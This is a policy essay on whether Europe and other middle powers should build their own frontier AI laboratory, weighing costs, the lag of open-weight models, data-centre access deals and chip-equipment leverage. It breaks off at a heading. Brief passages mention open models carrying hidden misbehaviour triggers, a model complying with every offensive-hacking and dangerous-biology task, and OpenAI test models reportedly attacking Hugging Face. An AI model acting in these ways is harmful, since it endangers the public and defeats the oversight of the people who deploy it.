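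In 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, around a third as many as Large 4. The project gave Swiss researchers a model they can study in full, a goal that did not require matching OpenAI.

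The United Arab Emirates has the money and energy for much larger data centres. But Chatham House points out that even Stargate UAE, the country's giant computing project, depends on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI.

### How Chinese developers came so close with fewer chips

The best argument against a $500 billion price is that several Chinese companies got within months of the frontier for far less. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over roughly the following year. Z.ai later made GLM-5.3. Its spending has presumably risen since, and its published figure leaves out chips it owns, but the difference is still very large.

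Better engineering explains some of this. DeepSeek, for example, compressed its model's record of the text already processed, so the model needs less memory to run. It also improved the "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the model's parameters work on each token, and trained its model to predict several tokens at once. In January 2025, the company released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 and which Epoch AI presumes cost a fraction as much to develop. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

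Followers can also learn from the leaders by reading published papers, studying how the best models behave, hearing which ideas failed, and training on the leaders' outputs. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. If following saved a lot of experimentation, final training runs should make up a larger share of a follower's research computing than of a leader's. MiniMax's share of 23% fits that idea, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Z.ai's share is also 12%, only slightly above OpenAI's 10%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and it covers only three companies.

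The low prices of Chinese models are also misleading, as Leicht argues. The few million dollars that a final training run costs do not include the years of experiments Chinese developers ran before it. China is not short of chips in the way Peru is. It has twice as much AI compute as the EU, even though one of its largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese companies can also build data centres for less money. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding chips.

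The remaining gap can be wide on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome. The best closed models gained full control of the program in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Overall, though, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model.

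### Whether a newcomer could repeat it

A European or Japanese laboratory would have some advantages that the Chinese companies lacked. It could buy Nvidia's best chips, as long as the US government allowed it to. Much of what Chinese engineers had to work out by trial and error is also now freely available, both in what DeepSeek and others have published and in trillion-parameter models that anyone can download and study.

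A publicly funded laboratory would be worse off than the Chinese companies in other ways. China had many AI engineers and several rich technology companies before the present race began. The laboratory could not easily copy MiniMax's alleged methods, because the leading companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competitors. The leaders can also use DeepSeek's published techniques, and they have more chips to use them on. Most importantly, the Chinese companies have come close to the frontier but have not overtaken it, so their success is better evidence that a laboratory can follow the leaders cheaply than that it can overtake them cheaply.

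Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had reached the frontier by July 2025, when its Grok 4 led several widely used benchmarks. This suggests the two years Leicht allows are realistic. But xAI was an American company with a very rich founder, and by the end of 2025 it was using some 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what the whole EU has today.

xAI found it harder to stay at the frontier than to reach it. Within a year of releasing Grok 4, it had agreed to rent its entire first data centre to Anthropic. Leicht takes this as a sign that companies see no business case in being second-best. A government might accept losses that xAI's investors would not, but it would have to accept them every year and explain to voters why the model they had paid for was no longer among the best.

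## Building a model that stays some months behind

A region that won't pay $500 billion but still wants its own model could build one that is always somewhat worse than the best. How much worse it can be depends on its purpose. A fallback model is useful even if it is a year old, because it is always available. A fast follower, which aims to stay a fixed number of months behind the frontier, is useful only if its models are nearly as good as the leaders'.

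### The case for a fallback

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the fullest case for fallback models. Its author joined the British government to work on its Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money. The author now worries that such decisions repeat an old mistake. In 1969, the World Bank advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery instead of steel. The country had no iron ore and little domestic demand for steel, and the world's most efficient producer was in neighbouring Japan. South Korea built its steelworks, POSCO, anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling it the most efficient in the world.

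The comparison with steel makes catching up in AI look easier than it is. POSCO had twelve years to catch up in an industry that changed slowly, and Japanese steelmakers gave it technical help. AI models go out of date within months, and the leading American laboratories do not allow competitors to distill their models.

The argument for a fallback holds even without the steel story. For most purposes a country needs a good model, but for a few it needs one about as good as its opponent's. The author's examples are national security and industries in which a small lead soon wins the whole market. Those are the areas where it is riskiest for a government to depend on Washington's permission or on Chinese software. The author would therefore still give priority to access to American models, but have a state-backed laboratory supply an "always-on fallback". Security agencies could build specialised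 systems on it, and companies could add their own data. A decent alternative would also help the region bargain over prices and access while American models were still on sale.

The proposal's weakness is that it offers a slightly behind model for the uses where being slightly behind does the most harm. A defence ministry cut off from the best American model would be glad to have it, but might still be outmatched. The author also wants the laboratory to "extend the open-source frontier". In December 2026, that means beating a Chinese model that is only about three months behind the leaders. That would take a fast follower, which would cost far more than a fallback.

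A more modest fallback would cover translation, office work, routine programming and the sorting of security alerts. A region deciding whether to train one should compare it with the best model it could download and store, which would also remain available after a cut-off. Downloaded models can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's test models attacked it in July, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

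### Leicht's two kinds of fast follower

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that "fast follower" can mean two things. One is a developer that does all its own research but more slowly than the leaders. Such a company needs almost as much money and talent as they do but finishes four months later, so it never gets to sell the best model available. Leicht calls this a "money drain".

A company selling such a model would struggle to find customers. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, many customers still pay for the most intelligent model, but costs fall enormously once an open model can do a given task. The regional company's model would be too weak for customers who need the best, and it would compete with free Chinese open-weight models for everyone else. The government could tell ministries to buy from the company, but taxpayers would then pay both to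 build the model and to use it.

The term can also mean a developer that watches the leaders, copies what works and perhaps trains on their models' answers. This approach is much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how far it could take a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Copying ideas helps less than one might expect, because the leaders copy too and can run more experiments.

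Distillation helps the follower more. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on hard science questions. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94% and 62%. But a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on the science questions. Distillation also can't fully replace large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower has to do itself. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

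Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and it usually has to work out the method first. A small academic team took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

The cheaper follower strategy works only if the leaders keep releasing their models. If they kept their best models in-house or released them only to chosen customers for six months, a developer that normally trailed by four months would be about ten months behind those models. A region most needs its own model when it loses access to foreign ones, but its follower would then lose the models it copies. It could learn from Chinese open-weight models instead, but would then trail the Chinese companies. The US government might also object to a follower that published its weights,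 since American companies would have only a few months to profit from each advance and to repair the flaws it exposed.

### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are the best guide to how closely a developer can follow the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

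A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November.

Epoch AI used a similar method in October to estimate a lag of six to seven months in cyber security. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of security tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.4, released in March, had scored 157, and two closed models from April had scored 162 and 165. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

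The table compares these results with three others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of how well models reason about photographs of furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2, and its parent standards agency, NIST, published the results.

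| Month (2026) | Open-weight model | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| December | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6–7 months |
| September | Best available | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 (British tests) | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 (British tests) | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
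| June | GLM-5.2 (American tests) | General ability | About 6 months |
| June | GLM-5.2 (American tests) | Cyber security | About 4 months |

The choice of tests seems to matter as much as the subject. Open models look weakest in cyber security in the first three rows, but the American tests of GLM-5.2 showed the opposite. The October and December figures are for different models, because Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Epoch AI did its calculation. Long tasks may produce longer lags because a model has to plan and avoid mistakes for hours. However, AISI has fewer long simulated attacks than short tasks, so it treats the long ones as weaker evidence.

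Developers can also train a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A government choosing a fallback should therefore run its own tests and keep them secret. These figures exclude models that leading laboratories have not released, so the true lag is longer.

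*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the length of a lag also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. Raschka measures backwards, by how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. A government planning a project also wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures from which one can work out both. Mozilla is a long-standing supporter of open software. It compares the length of task, in human working time, that each kind of model completes half the time. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubles every T months, the lag is

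L = T × log₂(1.74) ≈ 0.8T

The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, which puts open models 4.4 months behind. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, so they would need 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. On these figures, open models are slowly catching up. But METR, an American testing group, reported in November that the leading models' task lengths now double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*), so open models are probably no longer improving faster than closed ones.

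The gap also varies from month to month. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and open models then catch up. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been released seven months earlier.

An average lag can also hide a weakness in a particular skill. In the joint British and American tests reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was weak at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, may explain this. That is a hypothesis, but a model trained this way could well miss skills that those answers rarely show.

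### When a few months matter

A hospital that uses a model to summarise notes and draft letters can probably accept a lag of four months. It needs the model to be reliable, keep patients' data private and behave the same way next month as it does today. A downloaded model suits the hospital well because the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Mozilla's claim that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours is too optimistic for a hospital, where a model that succeeds half the time is no use. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the hospital can wait for the improvement.

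The hospital's computer network is different because someone may be attacking it. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that even a short lead can be decisive in cyber security, military and intelligence work, and some financial trading. A defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before attackers' tools are good enough to find them. But the hospital doesn't need to run such a model itself if its software suppliers have access to one and it installs their repairs promptly.

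A state may have the much bigger fear that a rival's best models could speed up the rival's research, including research on AI, and so turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Leicht, who thinks the American lead might realistically be twelve months, points out that a fast follower doesn't help in this case. The state would need the frontier model itself.

The public evidence does not yet show the leaders' advantage compounding, which should make the lag behind them grow. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three. AISI's figure for the lag in cyber security fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. These figures leave out unreleased models, however, and Epoch AI expects the leading companies to gain more from using AI in their own research over the next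 few years.

The same lag can also matter more if progress speeds up. At the pace in Mozilla's figures, a model 4.4 months behind can handle one-hour tasks when the newest models can handle tasks of an hour and three quarters. If progress became twice as fast, the newest models would be handling three-hour tasks by the time the follower could handle one-hour tasks. A government that expects this should put more effort into guaranteed access to the newest models than into building a follower, while one that doubts it can reasonably accept the lag.

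### Relying on Chinese open weights

For ordinary uses, a region can already download a model about three months behind the best, if it is willing to use a Chinese one. Chinese models are also cheap to run. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

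A government might not trust such a model with every task. Running it on domestic machines without an internet connection stops it from sending data to China, but it may still repeat the Chinese government's positions. Someone could also have trained it to misbehave only when a particular phrase or situation appears, and researchers still have no reliable way to find such triggers. This is a strong objection to using the model in an intelligence agency, but a weaker objection to using it to draft letters that a person will read.

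The region would also have to add its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, the model refused none of them. NIST was less critical and found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models.

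A region can be surer of keeping the open models it already has than of getting new ones. A frontier model can cost billions to develop, and publishing the weights makes it harder to recover that money. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba kept the weights of its two latest Qwen models private. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might change its policy on open weights if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. But Baidu began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, and Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights this summer. Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

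If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the copies already downloaded would fall further behind the frontier. A model three months behind today would be fifteen months behind in a year. The region could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which is six months behind, so the immediate loss would be about three months of progress. After that, the region would depend on Amazon to keep publishing weights and on the US government to allow it.

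If American companies also stopped releasing free models, a region would have to improve the last ones it had downloaded. AI Singapore already does this for languages, and a larger team with more chips could do it for programming or security work. A country that waited until then to hire the team would fall far behind before it produced anything. A region therefore has good reason to keep experienced engineers and some computing capacity at home, even if their own model is not among the best. Europe already has some of both in Mistral, which would become much more valuable if free alternatives were no longer released.

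## Buying access, bargaining and adopting instead of building

A region without a frontier laboratory could still do well with models built elsewhere. It could concentrate on using AI, offer American laboratories data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, or bargain using the parts of the chip supply chain it controls. Events since 2024 have begun to test the assumptions behind each of these plans.

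### Prospering below the frontier

The Brussels think tank Bruegel made an early case for adoption in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024). Companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so Bruegel expected most of the productivity gains to come from smaller, specialised applications built on existing models. These applications need far less computing power than a frontier model.

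Bruegel also argued that, besides computers, Europe lacks products through which to sell an expensive model. Microsoft can put a model into its office software and Google can put one into its search engine, but a European laboratory has no comparable product, and a publicly funded supercomputer would not supply the customers.

Some of Bruegel's figures make building look worse than it is. Bruegel calculated that an economy would have to produce €72 trillion a year, about four times the EU's output, to recover €1 trillion of annual investment in AI models. It assumed that AI would make the rest of the economy 3% more productive and that technology companies would collect half of the gain. But it counted only one year of a gain that would probably last, and €1 trillion a year is several times what even Leicht's $500 billion project would spend. Bruegel also expected companies to write off AI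 chips within a year, but Anthropic is now paying billions to rent xAI's older ones.

The point about customers has held up better. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, which Grimm and a colleague wrote just after the June export order, puts Mistral's revenue at less than 1% of Anthropic's. They argue that countries catch up by importing technology. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing, while Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports. South Korea is an awkward example, though, because it also used imported technology to build its own steel industry, against the World Bank's advice.

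### Who keeps the gains from AI

The economist Luis Garicano argues that most of the value will go to users if models become cheap and interchangeable. Suppose the best model saves an insurer €100 on each claim. The second-best model, which anyone can download, saves €90 and costs €5 to run, so the insurer would gain €85 by using it. The maker of the best model can therefore charge no more than €15. In general,

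highest price = V₁ − (V₂ − c₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are what the best and second-best models are worth to the user, and c₂ is the cost of using the second-best. If the second-best model saved only €40, the price could rise to €65 and the insurer would keep €35. The quality of the alternative decides how much the user keeps, and competition between insurers would pass some of that on to their customers.

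When models are cheap, the owners of scarce assets that complement them can also earn a lot. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht gives the example of a highly automated robot factory. A model suggests a better way to make a component, the factory tries it, and sensors send the results back to the model. Few factories could do this, so their owners could bargain for a large share of the profit. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign takeovers of such companies, because their owners may sell before they realise what the companies are worth. Chatham House regards Britain's loss of DeepMind, which Google bought for more than $500 million in 2014, as a warning about such takeovers.

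Europe and Japan have many good factories, but they face strong competition from China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings therefore advises middle powers to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other sectors where buyers care who controls the system as well as what it costs.

The adoption argument would fail if one supplier pulled far ahead. Grimm and the co-author favour adoption but doubt that models will become interchangeable. After using Claude Fable 5, they found Anthropic's previous model painful to use, even for tasks it had once seemed helpful for. They add that a slightly better model can decide who wins a lawsuit or a financial trade, so customers will pay a lot for a small advantage. Their evidence is partly the impression of two users, and the best downloadable models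 are still only about three months behind, though nobody can be sure the lag will stay that short.

Rationing would be worse for the insurer than a high price. It could still save €85 a claim with the second-best model, but if its American rivals had the best one, they could offer cheaper policies and take its customers. Leicht points out that adoption-first plans assume companies everywhere will compete with the same AI, an assumption that the restricted release of Mythos in April put in doubt. The damage would vary by industry. A manufacturer that learns of a new material a few months late may lose little if production takes two years to set up.

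Grimm and a co-author think that heavy use of American models would make the US government less likely to restrict them, because American companies would lose more revenue. That is plausible, but a cut-off would also do more damage to a region whose hospitals and banks had come to rely on the models, unless users could switch quickly to another supplier.

### The sovereignty movement's reply

A reader commenting on Grimm's essay objected that Europe's sovereignty movement is not trying to drive out the Americans or compete for supremacy. The reader accepts that Europe will rely on American technology for a long time. But they want Europe to own some models and other assets, even if these are "steps behind the frontier", because foreign suppliers could otherwise keep raising their prices. The reader calls the assumption that competition will prevent this "A BIG IF".

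The case for adoption depends on competition, but a second-rank European model would be a poor way to earn a share of the profits. Like any fast follower, it would lose customers both to free models and to better ones.

A European model could still save buyers money by giving them an alternative. In the insurer's case, a better second-best model lowers the price of the best one, even if the insurer never uses it. The European developer wouldn't receive that saving as revenue, which is a reasonable argument for a subsidy. But the model would lower prices further only if it were better than the free Chinese and American models, which already hold prices down.

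Owning a model may also tempt a government to protect it. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht worries that ministries will steer public bodies towards a weak domestic product to keep its developer in business. Leicht describes French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of a meeting trying to log in to a domestic video-call service, then give up and use the phone. The story is presumably exaggerated, but a hospital forced to use a worse model would have a more serious problem than a delayed meeting.

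### Data centres in return for access

Leicht's preferred alternative to building is a trade. The host country provides a site, permits and a power connection, so that a data centre of about a gigawatt can open within one to two years. An American laboratory or cloud company pays for the building and the chips and gets somewhere to run its models. In return, the laboratory promises in writing to sell the host country the same models it sells in the American market (access parity).

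A one-gigawatt site would be a serious offer. Filled with current Nvidia chips, it would have the computing power of roughly 1.4 to 1.9 million H100s, about as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The laboratories are short of computing power, and Leicht thinks they would also like to concentrate less of it in one country, where voters may turn against data centres.

Leicht would rather governments made these deals with laboratories than with Washington, because the US government can go back on an AI agreement over an unrelated dispute. For example, a laboratory with contracts and chips in Norway would have its own reasons to ask for an exemption if US officials planned to restrict exports. It might not get one, and Leicht hopes only that someone in the discussions will speak up for allies, at least when the security fears are not severe.

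The guarantee would cover ordinary commercial sales. To get a restricted model like Mythos, companies in the host country would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on their links with China. Leicht expects equal access for governments to be even harder to negotiate.

*Import Imperatives* suggests different protection against each way a supplier could cause harm:

- **Higher prices.** Customers should build systems that let them switch models.
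- **Shortages.** A country should buy from several suppliers with data centres in different places, because nobody can stockpile a model's future answers.
- **A complete cut-off.** A government should run its most sensitive services on secure domestic machines and keep a weaker model from a close ally, such as Mistral, in reserve.

Even Leicht, then, does not rely on contracts alone in the worst case.

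### What happened in Britain and Norway

In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. Three months later, the United States paused the deal. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, food standards and digital services tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users.

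British ministers insisted at the time that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the digital services tax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). Talks on the deal resumed in February 2026. By August, Washington was threatening 100% tariffs, and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax, as Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. In October, Kirkwood described the tax and online safety as still unresolved.

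This supports Leicht's distrust of deals with Washington, but the companies were not very reliable either. In April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a plan for 8,000 chips in north-east England that it could later expand to 31,000. OpenAI blamed regulation and energy costs, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) notes that it was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. Even if the project had gone ahead, 8,000 chips would have been about 1% of a gigawatt site, so Britain could hardly have demanded much in return for hosting them.

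Norway's project was much larger. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a 230-megawatt site at Narvik with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to take about half the capacity, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe*, but never signed an agreement with the site's developer, Nscale. In April, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI now plans to rent capacity from Microsoft.

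Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that one contractor is putting up three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and plans to finish in 2027. Norway will therefore get a data centre, somewhat late, but Leicht knows of no access guarantee in the deal. Leicht explains that the parties negotiated the deal before access became an urgent concern.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries hosting the new data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it has. Judging by Narvik, a host that wants this influence has to write it into the contract before it gives the project land and power. After construction, a government can still put pressure on the owner by raising taxes or changing the rules. Grimm and a co-author say American companies avoid building their biggest data centres in the EU partly because they fear this. The regulatory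 power that gives the EU influence over AI companies may therefore make it a less attractive host.

Most European countries would also struggle to build quickly enough. In October, Microsoft withdrew as the main customer of Nscale's first British data centre because its power supply was badly delayed, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026). Nscale also wants to build a gigawatt site in northern Norway, but the queue for grid connections there is already full and somebody would have to drop out, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026). The European data centre operators whom Grimm and a co-author interviewed all said that nobody would build at scale without subsidies. So although American companies would pay for the chips, the host country might still have to spend a substantial amount.

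No country has yet completed the trade that Leicht proposes. The failures in Britain and Norway involved announcements without firm commitments, and a signed contract with penalties might be more reliable.

### Why ASML gave the Netherlands so little leverage

A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that only a few firms can provide. The best example is ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. It also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. This makes ASML the company most likely to help a middle power resist US pressure.

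Dylan tested this in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over DUV exports to China. In October 2022, the United States restricted its own chip equipment sales to China and asked its allies to do the same. It needed their help because China could have recovered within a year or two with Dutch or Japanese suppliers, but would probably have taken decades to replace the American equipment on its own, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

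The Dutch agreed to a deal in January 2023 and imposed controls on ASML's most advanced DUV machines that June. In October, the United States extended its own rules to some of ASML's less advanced machines, although ASML makes them in the Netherlands. The Dutch adopted matching controls eleven months later.

ASML benefited from the delay. China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 because the Dutch government let it keep shipping. But the Dutch and US governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the remaining licences soon after the Americans complained. The former US officials mostly said they had held back because President Biden wanted good relations with allies. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation, and several now thought they should have pushed harder.

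ASML's dependence on the United States explains much of this. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and makes the machines under an American licence. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion in Europe. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, they would hurt their most valuable company, and Washington could then cut off its supply of parts.

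These interviews are limited evidence, because former American officials have little reason to admit that an ally worried them. The Dutch were also resisting a request to stop selling to China, and never threatened to withhold machines from America's suppliers. The case shows that having ASML did not let the Netherlands refuse for long, but not how Washington would react to a real threat, which some of Dylan's interviewees found hard to imagine.

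The pressure has continued with the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls with America's. The Dutch sent a delegation to lobby against it.

### Would a coalition do better?

After the June shutdown, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers combine their assets, as guywj recounts. The Netherlands would contribute ASML's machines, South Korea its high-bandwidth memory, Japan its chipmaking equipment, and Canada and Norway their energy. Germany would add industrial data and Britain its talent and security expertise.

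Dylan's essay sets three conditions for leverage, and the first is that the other side cannot easily replace what it would lose. ASML's machines meet this condition, and much of Japan's equipment probably does. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, but the American company Micron also makes some. Norwegian power and German data are attractive to AI companies, but withholding them would not halt American AI. The coalition would have perhaps three chokepoints and several useful things to trade.

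A threat is also believable only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the country making it. A coalition could help by compensating ASML for lost sales. This would cost at most about €32 billion a year, which a dozen rich countries could afford together. But existing machines would keep printing chips for some time, at least while ASML's engineers serviced them. The coalition's members also buy chips, so any shortage would hurt them too.

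Finally, the members must be able to withstand retaliation. A larger coalition is not clearly better at this, because each new member brings something for Washington to threaten as well as an asset to bargain with. Eastern Europe relies on American troops to deter Russia, and Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection. Brookings expects that even a cautious joint effort might lead Washington to restrict chip exports, tighten cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage members. It therefore advises against using chokepoints as pressure at all.

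Washington may also object to the coalition itself. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August said members cannot also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether officials sent it.

To use ASML as leverage, EU countries would first have to act together. In *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, van der Lugt (2024) called American pressure on ASML a European problem. But each EU country still licenses its own exports, so the United States can negotiate with just the Netherlands.

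The coalition's chances depend on what it asks for. American companies already want to sell their models abroad, so the United States would give up fairly little by promising not to discriminate against allied customers. Washington would resist much harder if the coalition demanded control over how Americans train or use AI. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* goes partway toward such a demand by recommending that middle powers use their leverage to ensure that any superintelligent AI refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. That would protect them against a much worse danger than losing access, but they would also need a way to check that the model would refuse.

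### Bargaining before building

Guywj argues that allies should try this coalition before they commit $500 billion to a laboratory. Washington could defeat either project by offering members separate deals, but a failed negotiation would cost far less than a failed laboratory. If the coalition held together but still could not get access, its members could use the same organisation to build the laboratory.

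Trying it first isn't free, because building gets more expensive in the meantime. Leicht guesses that six months of delay adds at least $100 billion. Suppose the members would otherwise start building today, and that successful bargaining would make the laboratory unnecessary. If a failed attempt adds d billion dollars to the eventual cost, bargaining first is cheaper on average when its chance of success is greater than

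d / (500 + d)

A six-month attempt to bargain for access needs about a 17% chance of success to break even, and a year's attempt, which adds $200 billion, needs about 29%. Those odds don't seem out of reach if the goal is a promise of equal commercial access. If the members were never going to spend $500 billion, they would lose much less by trying.

The two projects would fail somewhat differently, though. Under Leicht's plan, a country that left the laboratory project would lose its money. A bargaining coalition has no such penalty, and any member could defect at any time by issuing an export licence. But the coalition only needs to stay together for months, while a laboratory's sponsors have to resist pressure for years. After a failed threat, Washington would also be on guard and might restrict the chips that a laboratory would need. That is a good reason to begin with a modest request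 while quietly securing chips.

### How the alternatives compare with building

| | Public cost | Time before it helps | Reversibility | If Washington cuts off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Low, mainly training and machines to run models | Weeks to years, depending on the user | Easy if users can switch models | Stored open-weight models keep working |
| Host data centres | Power, grid connections and perhaps subsidies | One to two years, or longer if power is late | Contracts can end, but buildings last for decades | The guarantee probably fails, though the chips remain |
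| Pool chokepoints | Low unless members carry out a threat | Months to agree, longer to have an effect | Members can drop a threat but may not regain trust | Members have a way to retaliate |
| Build | About $500 billion over four years | About two years | Hard, though others might buy the chips | The existing model keeps working |

Hosting could give a region more protection in a crisis than the contract suggests. An American laboratory would have to obey an order to withdraw its model, but the chips would still be in the host country. If a non-American company owned them, as the British firm Nscale does at Narvik, the host government could ask it to run a stored open-weight model on them. A host should try to settle this in the contract, since Microsoft and OpenAI will not want to lose machines they are paying for.

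Building at the frontier gives the best protection against a complete cut-off, but a region with a stored Chinese model and enough machines to run it would be only about three months behind when the cut-off began. The gap would grow if the cut-off lasted, because a working laboratory could keep improving its model with the chips it had. A region that spent $500 billion on building, instead of storing a free model, would mostly be insuring itself against a cut-off that lasted for years.

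## Whether another developer makes the race more dangerous

A frontier laboratory in Europe or Japan would serve as insurance for its own region, but it would also compete with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies. That competition could add to race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work or speed up releases for fear that a rival will get ahead. If it did, it could put everyone in more danger, including the taxpayers who funded the laboratory.

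*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time to learn how to control advanced AI and draws money and people away from that work. Racing also encourages secrecy, makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety, and tempts programmers to loosen the restraints on their systems. How much one more developer would add to these dangers depends largely on how close it gets to the leaders.

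### The standard model of a race

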